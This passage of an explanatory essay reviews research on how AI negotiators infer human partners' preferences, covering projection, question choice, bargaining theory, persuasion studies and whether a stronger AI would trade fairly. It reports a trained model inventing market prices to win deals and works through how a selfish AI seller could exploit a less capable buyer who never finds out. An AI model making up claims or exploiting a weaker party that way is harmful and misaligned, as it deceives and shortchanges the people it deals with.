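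Better records could avoid this, for example if they covered the same buyers before and after someone explained the contract to them, or included how satisfied the buyers were a year later. An AI that treated the later judgment as the better guide could use it to sort past buyers into date types and price types, then count how each type behaves.

Suppose the AI finds that 80% of date types chose the package with the early date when offered it, and so did 35% of price types. When a new buyer chooses that package, the AI can raise its probability that they are a date type from 0.30 to 0.49 without assuming any value of β. That is above one third, so the trade is worth offering.

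## How well language models read the other side in negotiations

A language model in a negotiation usually reads the conversation and writes the next message without sorting buyers into types or multiplying probabilities. Its picture of the partner is implicit in what it writes. Testing that picture requires knowing the partner's true values, so researchers usually assign them by giving each side a private table of points and telling it to earn as many as it can.

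### Negotiations with a known answer

*Mind or Message?* used 40 invented scenarios, each about a job offer or a supplier contract. Every scenario had five issues with five possible settlements each, for 3,125 possible deals. Two issues suited a trade like the one in the machine sale. On another the two sides wanted opposite things, on another they wanted the same thing, and the last hardly mattered to either side.

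Language models from two families bargained over these scenarios in 160 pairs. Half the pairs had instructions to describe their priorities truthfully, and the other half had permission to mislead. The models reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns, but the deals were poor:

- Only 0.7% were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other.
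- The average deal wasted 20.5% of the points the two sides could have earned together.
- In 76.6% of deals, the models missed the best settlement of the compatible issue, even though both sides wanted it.

Someone who picked at random among the deals acceptable to both sides would miss that settlement 75.2% of the time and waste 24.1% of the points. The models therefore gained a few points from their six turns of conversation, but no advantage on the compatible issue. Pairs permitted to mislead wasted 21.6% of the points and truthful pairs 19.5%, a gap small enough to be chance.

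The researchers then had one language model read each finished transcript from each side's position under nine conditions, for a total of 2,880 readings. Each comparison changed one thing, such as the reader's own payoffs, and kept the partner's offers the same.

In the basic condition, the reader named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised the compatible issue as compatible 36.9% of the time, and its estimate of the partner's reservation value was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. Its confidence averaged 0.54 when it had the top priority right and 0.52 when it had it wrong, so a negotiator couldn't use that confidence to decide which guesses to check.

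Deals were only slightly better when the negotiators read the other side more accurately. They wasted 20.0% of the points in the more accurate half of the negotiations and 21.3% in the other half. The gap was larger on the compatible issue, which they settled in the best way 26.7% of the time in the more accurate half and 18.8% in the other. The researchers measured accuracy after the negotiations had ended, so these figures don't show that better reading caused the better deals.

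### Projection in a language model

Human negotiators tend to assume that the other side shares their priorities, and the model reading the transcript showed the same tendency. To measure the effect, the researchers cast the model as an outsider with its own interests in such deals and varied only those interests.

| Condition | Partner's top priority correct | Average error in reservation value |
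|---|---|---|
| Negotiator reading their own transcript | 51.2% | 22.9 |
| Outsider | 53.8% | 22.7 |
| Outsider with the partner's priorities | 66.6% | 22.2 |
| Outsider with reversed priorities | 51.6% | 22.3 |
| Partner's messages reworded as assertive | 52.5% | 23.3 |
| Partner's messages reworded as accommodating | 47.2% | 22.8 |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% | 23.4 |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% | 22.3 |

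With the same partner, the reader was right 15 percentage points more often when its own priorities matched the partner's than when they were reversed. Rewording the partner's messages had about a third of that effect.

These numbers fit a simple model in which the reader copies its own top priority 15% of the time and otherwise works from the transcript, with 61% accuracy. Copying is always right when the priorities match and always wrong when they are reversed, so the predicted accuracies are:

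- matching priorities: 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.61) = 67%
- reversed priorities: 0.85 × 0.61 = 52%

If this is roughly what happens, misreading the transcript is a bigger problem for the reader than projection. With reversed priorities, misreading accounts for 33 wrong answers in every 100, and projection accounts for 15.

The simple model also explains why reversing the priorities lowered the outsider's score by only about 2 points compared with the ordinary condition, while matching them raised it by 13. The two sides had different top priorities in every scenario, so copying was already wrong in the ordinary condition. A test in which the characters want similar things would make a model look much better at reading people than it is.

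Some projection could be reasonable here. A reader that doesn't know where the tables came from might treat its own table as one example of what people in such deals want. With five issues, Laplace's rule then raises the chance that the partner shares the reader's top priority from 1/5 to 1/3 before it reads any of the negotiation. *Mind or Message?* counts any such shift as an error, which is too strict for a reader from the same population as the partner. That standard is fair for an AI bargaining with a human if the AI's own priorities are no evidence about what humans want.

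It might help to make a model commit to a guess about the partner before it sees its own payoffs. *Mind or Message?* suggests this but doesn't test it. An AI with its own values couldn't easily set them aside like this, though it could give the transcript to a separate system that doesn't have them.

In another condition, the reader had to report what its partner believed about the reader's own top priority. Its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper concludes that models follow the shared conversation better than the private values behind it. But the same model answered for both sides, so it was predicting how a copy of itself would read the same text. Simulation should work unusually well in that case, and an AI negotiating with a human doesn't have that advantage.

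### Does a junior partner seem to want different things?

The conditions with "senior" and "junior" partners are the closest test of whether an AI misjudges what someone wants because it thinks less of them. The partners said and offered the same things, and only their description changed. The reader identified the top priority equally often for both. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.8 to 2.8 percentage points, which rules out an effect nearly as large as that of projection.

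The description slightly changed how far the reader thought the partner could be pushed. The reader estimated a senior partner's reservation value to be 1.1 points higher than a junior partner's. Its average error rose by almost the same amount, which implies that its guesses were nearly always too high. The true value was 30% of the most each side could earn, and the average error was about 23 points, so a typical guess was around 53%.

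A negotiator that overestimates its partner's reservation value protects the partner by offering them more than it needs to. In the machine sale, an AI that offers the least it thinks the human will accept leaves them with 40 points if it knows their true reservation value, and with 63 if its guess is 23 points too high. Describing the human as junior instead of senior would leave them with about one point less.

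This is reassuring evidence about rank, but much weaker evidence about a capability gap. Seniority here meant experience, and someone new to a job can still reason very well. The partner was also a language model that made fluent, sensible offers, so the model reading it had no blunders to interpret. The danger in the machine sale came from a refusal that the AI could explain either as a preference or as a mistake. A model that thinks its partner is incompetent might assume a mistake more often, but these transcripts gave it few chances to do so.

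These results also all come from a single reader model. Projection ranged from 13.8 to 17.5 points across the model families that wrote the transcripts, but another reader might project less or pay more attention to labels. In Kim's guessing-game experiments, most models changed their guesses sharply depending on whether their opponents were humans or AIs. This suggests that the kind of mind a model thinks it faces could matter more than its partner's rank. A better test would use the same transcript throughout, with some real mistakes in it, and change only whether the partner is described as a human, an AI or a person who struggles with numbers.

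### From knowing priorities to using them

Cosentino and colleagues told some models what the other side wanted. These models could report the preferences but gained little from knowing them. The researchers used a language model to extract the beliefs stated in the negotiating models' reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important terms and the right direction, such as "wants a lower price". By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were correct, and even uninformed models did better than chance.

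The instructions also described the partner's most important terms as leverage and advised offering just enough for the partner to accept. Even so, when the two sides wanted different options, such as different warranties, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it, with a difference of less than $1,000.

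Across 123 deals for a saloon car, the first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price well, while the weights the buyer and seller put on price predicted it poorly.

This may be partly because the models followed their instructions, which told both sides that making a deal is important and that any deal above the reservation value is better than none. A seller that takes this advice seriously may use what it knows about the buyer to please the buyer. The evidence that information hurt sellers is also weaker than the evidence that it helped buyers. By a rough calculation, the informed sellers' average loss is less than twice its standard error, while the buyers' gain is more than three times its standard error.

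Knowing the other side's preferences did make deals more efficient. When both sides had this information, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053, and DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar improvement. But the side that had the information didn't reliably benefit from it.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to write down, before each offer, something they would give up and something they would demand in return. The proposals were sensible but didn't fit together. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Deals between informed models came no closer to efficiency, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

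Training may work better than instructions. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters on several negotiation games. In most of their experiments, the model learned only from the value of its final deals. In one, they trained it to read the partner directly, using examples in which GPT-5.2 wrote out three steps:

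1. *Infer* what the partner wants.
2. *Act* by choosing a move.
3. *Anticipate* how the partner will respond to that move.

The table shows average results across four games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Average result |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.454 |
| Same model, only told to follow the three steps | 0.353 |
| Trained on GPT-5.2's moves | 0.500 |
| Trained on its moves and written reasoning about the partner | 0.546 |
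| GPT-5.2 itself | 0.567 |

Telling the untrained model to follow the steps made it perform worse, most of all in a five-issue job negotiation, where its score fell from 0.476 to 0.221. The small model could already infer preferences fairly well, with 62% accuracy, but it predicted the partner's next action correctly only about 54% of the time. Training raised its accuracy at inferring preferences to between 63% and 71%, and its accuracy at predicting the next action by roughly 30 percentage points.

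Across the trained versions, better deals were associated with better prediction of the next action, but not with better inference of preferences. An AI can know exactly how much a buyer values each issue and still fail to predict that the buyer will refuse an offer.

Knowing preferences may still be important. Inference accuracy varied by only a few percentage points across the trained versions, too little to reveal much of a relationship with anything. Hua and colleagues also didn't change one ability while holding the other fixed. A model might need to know what its partner wants before it can predict the partner's response, and 62% accuracy might already be enough for that.

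### Comparisons with people

Results from negotiations between AIs may not carry over to human partners. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and two universities, compared how people and machines play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has their own value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns proposing swaps, and they can see each other's chips and trades but not values.

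In one study, 216 people played 144 trading games in groups of three, for real money. The researchers then replayed the games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, programs written specially for this game. The Bayesian agents gained the most, capturing 74% of the possible gains from trade in the simplest version. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

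Behaviour differed even where the totals were equal. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and in a survey afterwards they often mentioned fairness. The language models showed no such preference for equal numbers and sometimes offered five chips for one. Their proposals created little value but were usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, despite frequent refusals.

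The Bayesian agents' success depended on assuming that players never accept a losing trade or refuse a winning one. An agent that assumes this rules out any possible value that conflicts with another player's choices, so if a person makes one careless trade, the agent could permanently rule out that person's true value.

This never happened in the experiment, because Bayesian agents played only against each other and all followed the rule. People played only against other people, so the study doesn't show how any of these programs would do against a human. It also measured results and trading patterns, not what the language models believed about the other players. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are 2024 models, so the comparison of totals is out of date.

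Fewer studies have people negotiate with an AI directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes one by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played their suppliers. The models reproduced many of the patterns found in negotiations between humans, but they bargained stably only when they were given a minimum profit. These results alone don't show whether the models correctly inferred what the retailers wanted.

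*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) used a face-reading robot rather than a language model. Sixty-six students each negotiated two shared holidays with it, choosing the destination, accommodation, season and activities. In one session, the robot used a general system for judging emotion from faces. In the other, it used one that had adapted to that student during a practice negotiation and kept adapting.

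With the adapted system, the robot scored 0.022 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040), and the students conceded more. The students' own scores did not change significantly. In the first sessions alone, the effect was smaller and could have been zero.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from understanding people better. The adapted system's readings varied much more than the general system's, and the robot adjusted its demands as the readings changed, so the gain may have come only from larger changes making it bargain differently. Faces could still be useful to an AI, since a tense expression can warn of a refusal before it comes. But an expression shows how someone feels about the whole offer, and the AI would still have to work out which part they dislike.

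A more direct test is to show a language model one side's past offers and ask what that side wants. Keskin and colleagues cite work by Kuru and colleagues that does this. Using offers alone would help distinguish what a model learns from a partner's choices and what it learns from their words. *Mind or Message?* does not separate the two.

### What a better price shows

When two negotiators differ in ability, the stronger one may get better prices. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, a trial by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Claude agents bought and sold real personal belongings on behalf of employees, with no human involved in the bargaining. More capable agents sold for more and bought for less. People whose agents do badly may have no way of noticing, because they don't see the price a stronger agent would have got.

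This is evidence that a capability gap can cost the weaker side money, but much weaker evidence that more capable models understand values better. When the only issue is the price of a single item, each side already knows whether the other wants a higher or lower price. The main unknown is the other side's reservation value, and a negotiator can get much better prices without getting better at estimating it.

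Hua and colleagues trained a small model to negotiate prices, rewarding it only for the final price. In one of their games, the model's average opening offer as a buyer before training was 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget. After training, it opened at 36% of its limit and almost never revealed it. Its share of the available gain rose from 17.4% to 83.8%.

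In another price game, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer had a target of $209. The untrained model offered $209 straight away and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, turned down $250, and bought the item for $190. It had learned to start low and raise its offers slowly, which would work on many sellers whatever they cared about.

The AI buyer had also learned to cite market prices for similar items, although the game provided no such information and it made some of them up. It mentioned market comparisons in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after imitating examples of successful bargaining. A human who knows much less than the AI would have trouble telling which of these claims are true, so the AI could get a better price because of the gap in knowledge, even if it had no insight into the human.

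Training raised scores much less in the games where the two sides had to discover each other's priorities. The score rose from 0.476 to 0.503 in a game about dividing food, water and firewood between two campers, and from 0.479 to 0.594 in the five-issue job negotiation. The camping game left less room to improve, since GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached only 0.559. Still, the results suggest that haggling well and trading well across issues are partly separate skills.

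More capable models don't always get a larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. When the seller was GPT-5.2, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. This advantage could disappear when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models.

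How the two sides divided the gains depended mostly on what the instructions told each agent about the cost of delay. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A model told that it loses little by waiting can hold out for better terms, as Schelling's obstinate bargainer does, without knowing any more about its partner's values.

Stronger models were better at avoiding bad deals. In negotiations between the weakest models, 19.2% of contracts left one side with a loss, compared with none between the strongest. The models had the formulas for their own profits, so a stronger model could avoid a loss by calculating correctly. A human without the time or ability to do the same calculation might also agree to a losing deal.

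Skill at haggling can get in the way of finding a good trade. After Hua and colleagues trained their model in the first price game, its score on the job negotiation was 0.371, down from 0.479 before any training. In the machine sale, a negotiator like that might win an excellent price after a long argument without discovering that the buyer would gladly have paid it for early delivery.

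## Asking the human, and whether the stronger side has reason to

An AI selling a machine can ask the buyer what they want. One honest answer can replace many rounds of offers. The AI can also learn about an issue it had left out of its model, such as noise, by asking an open question like "Is there anything else you're worried about?"

### Choosing what to ask

A negotiator can ask only a few questions before the other side loses patience, so it matters which ones it picks. The standard method is to choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one that should reduce uncertainty the most on average. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in bits is

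−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a yes. It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain is the uncertainty about the buyer's answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the AI already knew the buyer's type.

Suppose the AI again gives a 0.30 probability that the buyer is the date type, and that the two types would answer as follows.

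| Question | Date type says yes | Price type says yes | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like a lower price? | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Could you decide by Friday? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Is delivery urgent? | 90% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Would you pay full price for the early date? | 90% | 10% | 0.46 |

The AI can't predict the answer to the Friday question, but it would learn nothing about the human's type from asking, because both types answer alike. The last question is the best one to ask. A yes raises the probability of the date type from 0.30 to 0.79, and a no lowers it to 0.05. If the AI offers the trade after a yes and the halfway deal after a no, its average result rises from 50 points to about 55.

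An answer can be informative and still be useless for the deal. If half of all buyers prefer a blue machine, asking a buyer about colour yields a full bit of information, but the answer is worth nothing to a seller who can supply either colour at no extra cost. A negotiator should therefore also consider whether the answer could change its offer.

### Teaching language models to ask and to learn

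Language models can write sensible questions but are poor at fitting them to earlier answers. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) had a model list possible solutions to a guessing game and discard those that contradicted earlier answers. The model then proposed several questions, and the program asked the one with the highest expected information gain. In 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask good questions.

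Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a Bayesian program that chooses questions by expected gain, then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. In one task, a simulated user had hidden weights on eight attributes of films. The model could ask the user to compare ten pairs of films, and then had to recommend one of 40 others. Before training, its recommendations ranked about halfway down the user's list, no better than chance. After training, they ranked about 10% of the way down, close to the Bayesian program's 7%.

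The training worked best when the model also learned to write down its estimate of the weights before each question. Models that learned only which questions to ask gathered plenty of information but often failed to turn it into a good recommendation. The skill didn't transfer to a type of task missing from the training.

How the AI turns an interview into weights also matters. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) had a language model interview simulated renters looking for a flat. When the model set the weights directly, its predictions were worse than those from one fixed set of weights for everybody. The predictions improved when the model only ranked the features by importance and a separate program drew possible weights from that ranking.

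An AI can also learn between questions by watching what people choose. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with flight bookings in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (last revised January 2026). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then saw which one a simulated user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's preferred flight from new sets of three after these rounds. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

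| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Same model, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Same model, trained on a Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

The untrained model did not improve over four more rounds, and the best untrained model in the study reached only 58%. Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because a model can learn from the guesses how much it can reasonably conclude from the evidence so far. Unlike the film skill, this skill carried over to related tasks. The same Gemma model improved from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending products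 in an online shop.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) later examined the two trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The models' internal activity also showed that the version trained on correct answers held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Language models in negotiations show a similar gap between the information they hold about preferences and what they use.

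Real people were harder to predict than simulated ones. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and their choices often contradicted what they had stated. The untrained models did fairly well from the start by assuming common tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights, but again didn't improve. The models with Bayesian training improved and beat the Bayesian program, which assumes that people never choose against their preferences.

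### When an honest answer is costly

The users in these experiments had no reason to mislead the assistant, but a buyer does if the seller might use the answer against them. Suppose the AI asks what matters most and offers the halfway deal to anyone who says "price". A buyer who cares most about the date but says "price" gets 50 points. If they tell the truth, they get 70 if the AI offers the trade, but only 40 if it pushes them down to their reservation value. The buyer should be honest only if they trust the AI to offer the trade.

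The AI can avoid relying on trust by offering both packages at once and letting the buyer choose. The date type gets 70 from the trade and 50 from the halfway deal, while the price type gets 30 from the trade and 50 from the halfway deal. Each type does best by choosing the package meant for it, so the AI can learn the buyer's type from the choice.

It is harder to get people to reveal their reservation values. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single item. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a profitable trade exists. Both sides care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee all of the following:

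- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by misrepresenting its value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to add money.

Suppose the buyer values the item at $60 and the seller values it at $40. If the buyer pays the seller's $40 and the seller receives the buyer's $60, whatever they each report about their own value, the buyer has no reason to understate and the seller has no reason to overstate. But somebody else has to supply the missing $20. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof implies that no other procedure satisfying the first three conditions needs a smaller subsidy on average.

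If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, even the best procedure without a subsidy completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. It loses about 16% of the possible gains, including the $20 gain in this example.

The theorem still applies to a more intelligent AI, because the obstacle is private information rather than poor reasoning. If the AI could work out the buyer's value from other evidence, that value would no longer be private and the theorem would stop applying. More sales might then go through, but the AI could also charge the buyer almost everything the item is worth to them. The theorem doesn't directly cover the machine sale, where there are only two types of buyer and both sides know the halfway deal is acceptable.

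### Answers that depend on the asking

Even an honest buyer may not have a fixed answer to give. From the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied *preference reversals*, in which people rank two options differently depending on how they are asked. For example, many people choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, but demand a higher price to sell the second. One explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they set a price. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked instead of recalling ones they already have.

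An AI might therefore infer one set of weights by asking "How much extra would you pay for early delivery?" and another by asking "Which of these packages do you want?" It could ask in several ways and rely only on the preferences that are consistent across the answers. The problem is probably worst for unfamiliar options of similar value, like these gambles. A buyer whose factory is idle is likely to want the machine early however the AI asks. The homeowner may never have decided what "the same" means, so their answers are more likely to depend on the question.

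A skilled negotiator could also choose the question that produces the most convenient answer, or argue the human into that answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, mostly about UK policy issues. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people could donate from a £1 bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

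The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

An AI that understands a buyer poorly might still talk them into a deal, because persuasion may not require understanding the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to individuals helps. One study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while a larger set of experiments found that tailoring had only small effects and attributed persuasiveness to the number of facts instead.

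Hackenburg and colleagues didn't study bargaining, though. Their participants had little or no money at stake and no reason to treat the other side as an opponent, whereas a buyer expects a seller to argue for a high price. The researchers also note that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they found that AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that there was no detectable effect on new donations. But in a negotiation, persuasion only has to last until the human signs. If the AI convinces a buyer that a late delivery will do no harm, the buyer may change their mind a month later, when the contract is already binding.

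### Would a much stronger AI trade at all?

All of this assumes that the AI wants a deal. Some people who worry about advanced AI doubt that it would, and point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, argues that people who make this comparison misidentify the obstacle to trade.

Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, finding leaks in walls or leaving the kitchen. Humans can't get most of this by force. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. She thinks we don't hire them because we can't make them understand what we want or that we would pay for it. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Humans and AIs, however, can talk to each other and make agreements.

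An AI might have concepts that humans can't grasp, but Grace thinks simple trades don't need them. "Leave the house and we won't kill you" would already benefit both people and ants. This reply is good for simple exchanges but less convincing for the homeowner's deal, which depends on what one phrase means.

Critics reply that trade requires more than communication. The weaker side must be able to refuse, or the stronger side must choose to respect a refusal. People communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, but they own these animals and set the terms. Slave owners could likewise talk to the people they enslaved. Grace is right that force can't obtain everything, but threats can obtain much of the rest.

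Useful trades may also run out. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, but she doesn't assume this will happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and she expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while. Comparative advantage could also keep some trades worthwhile. Suppose a human cleaner does $10 worth of work an hour for $5. An AI can gain by hiring the cleaner even if its robots clean better, as long as the robots have more valuable work to do.

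But comparative advantage assumes that both sides keep what they own. If the land and energy that support the cleaner could run another robot earning $30 an hour, a selfish AI would gain more by taking them than by trading. So whether humans remain worth trading with depends on their property and legal rights as well as their skills.

### Knowing without caring

An AI that respected those rights only because it had to would still have little reason to want a good deal for the human. In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), the AI risk writer Rob Bensinger answered people who thought a superintelligent AI would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions. He agreed that it might understand exactly what its makers meant. But he argued that it would act on that understanding only if its goals already led it to, and that learning more about human values wouldn't by itself change those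 goals.

Bensinger's argument applies most easily to an AI whose programmers write its goals by hand, which isn't how developers build language models. Critics add that today's models usually understand people's intentions and carry them out. This is some evidence that training can give a model both abilities, but it doesn't show that one follows from the other. A model can also serve its client faithfully without caring about the person it negotiates with.

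A selfish seller can still have good reason to learn what a buyer values. Suppose it can make one final offer and doesn't know the buyer's type. If it wants an offer that both types will accept, the best it can do is take six sevenths of the price range and give up the date, which earns it 60 points. If it knew the type, it could still get 60 from a price type, but 83 from a date type. With 30% date types, its average would rise from 60 to 67. Knowing the type is therefore worth up to 7 points to the seller, and it does better not to find out if doing so would use up more than that.

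Date types do worse when the seller is accurately informed, keeping 40 points instead of the 74 that the ignorant seller's offer leaves them. The seller doesn't have to ask which type it faces, because it can offer two packages designed so that each type picks the one that leaves it with exactly 40.

The seller needs an accurate model of the buyer only because the buyer can refuse. If the seller could take the equivalent of 90 points by force, it would do better than under any deal the buyer would accept, and the buyer's weights would be irrelevant. The weights would also matter less if the seller could persuade almost any buyer to accept almost any package.

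Repeated deals can give a selfish seller a reason to treat the buyer fairly. Suppose a date type discovers that the seller pushed them down to 40, and insists on the halfway deal next time. The seller then gets 83 from the first sale and 50 from the second, for a total of 133, which is less than the 140 it would have got by offering the fair trade twice. But if the buyer never finds out, the seller gets 83 both times, for a total of 166. A much less capable buyer is less likely to find out, so the capability gap weakens the selfish seller's main reason to be fair.
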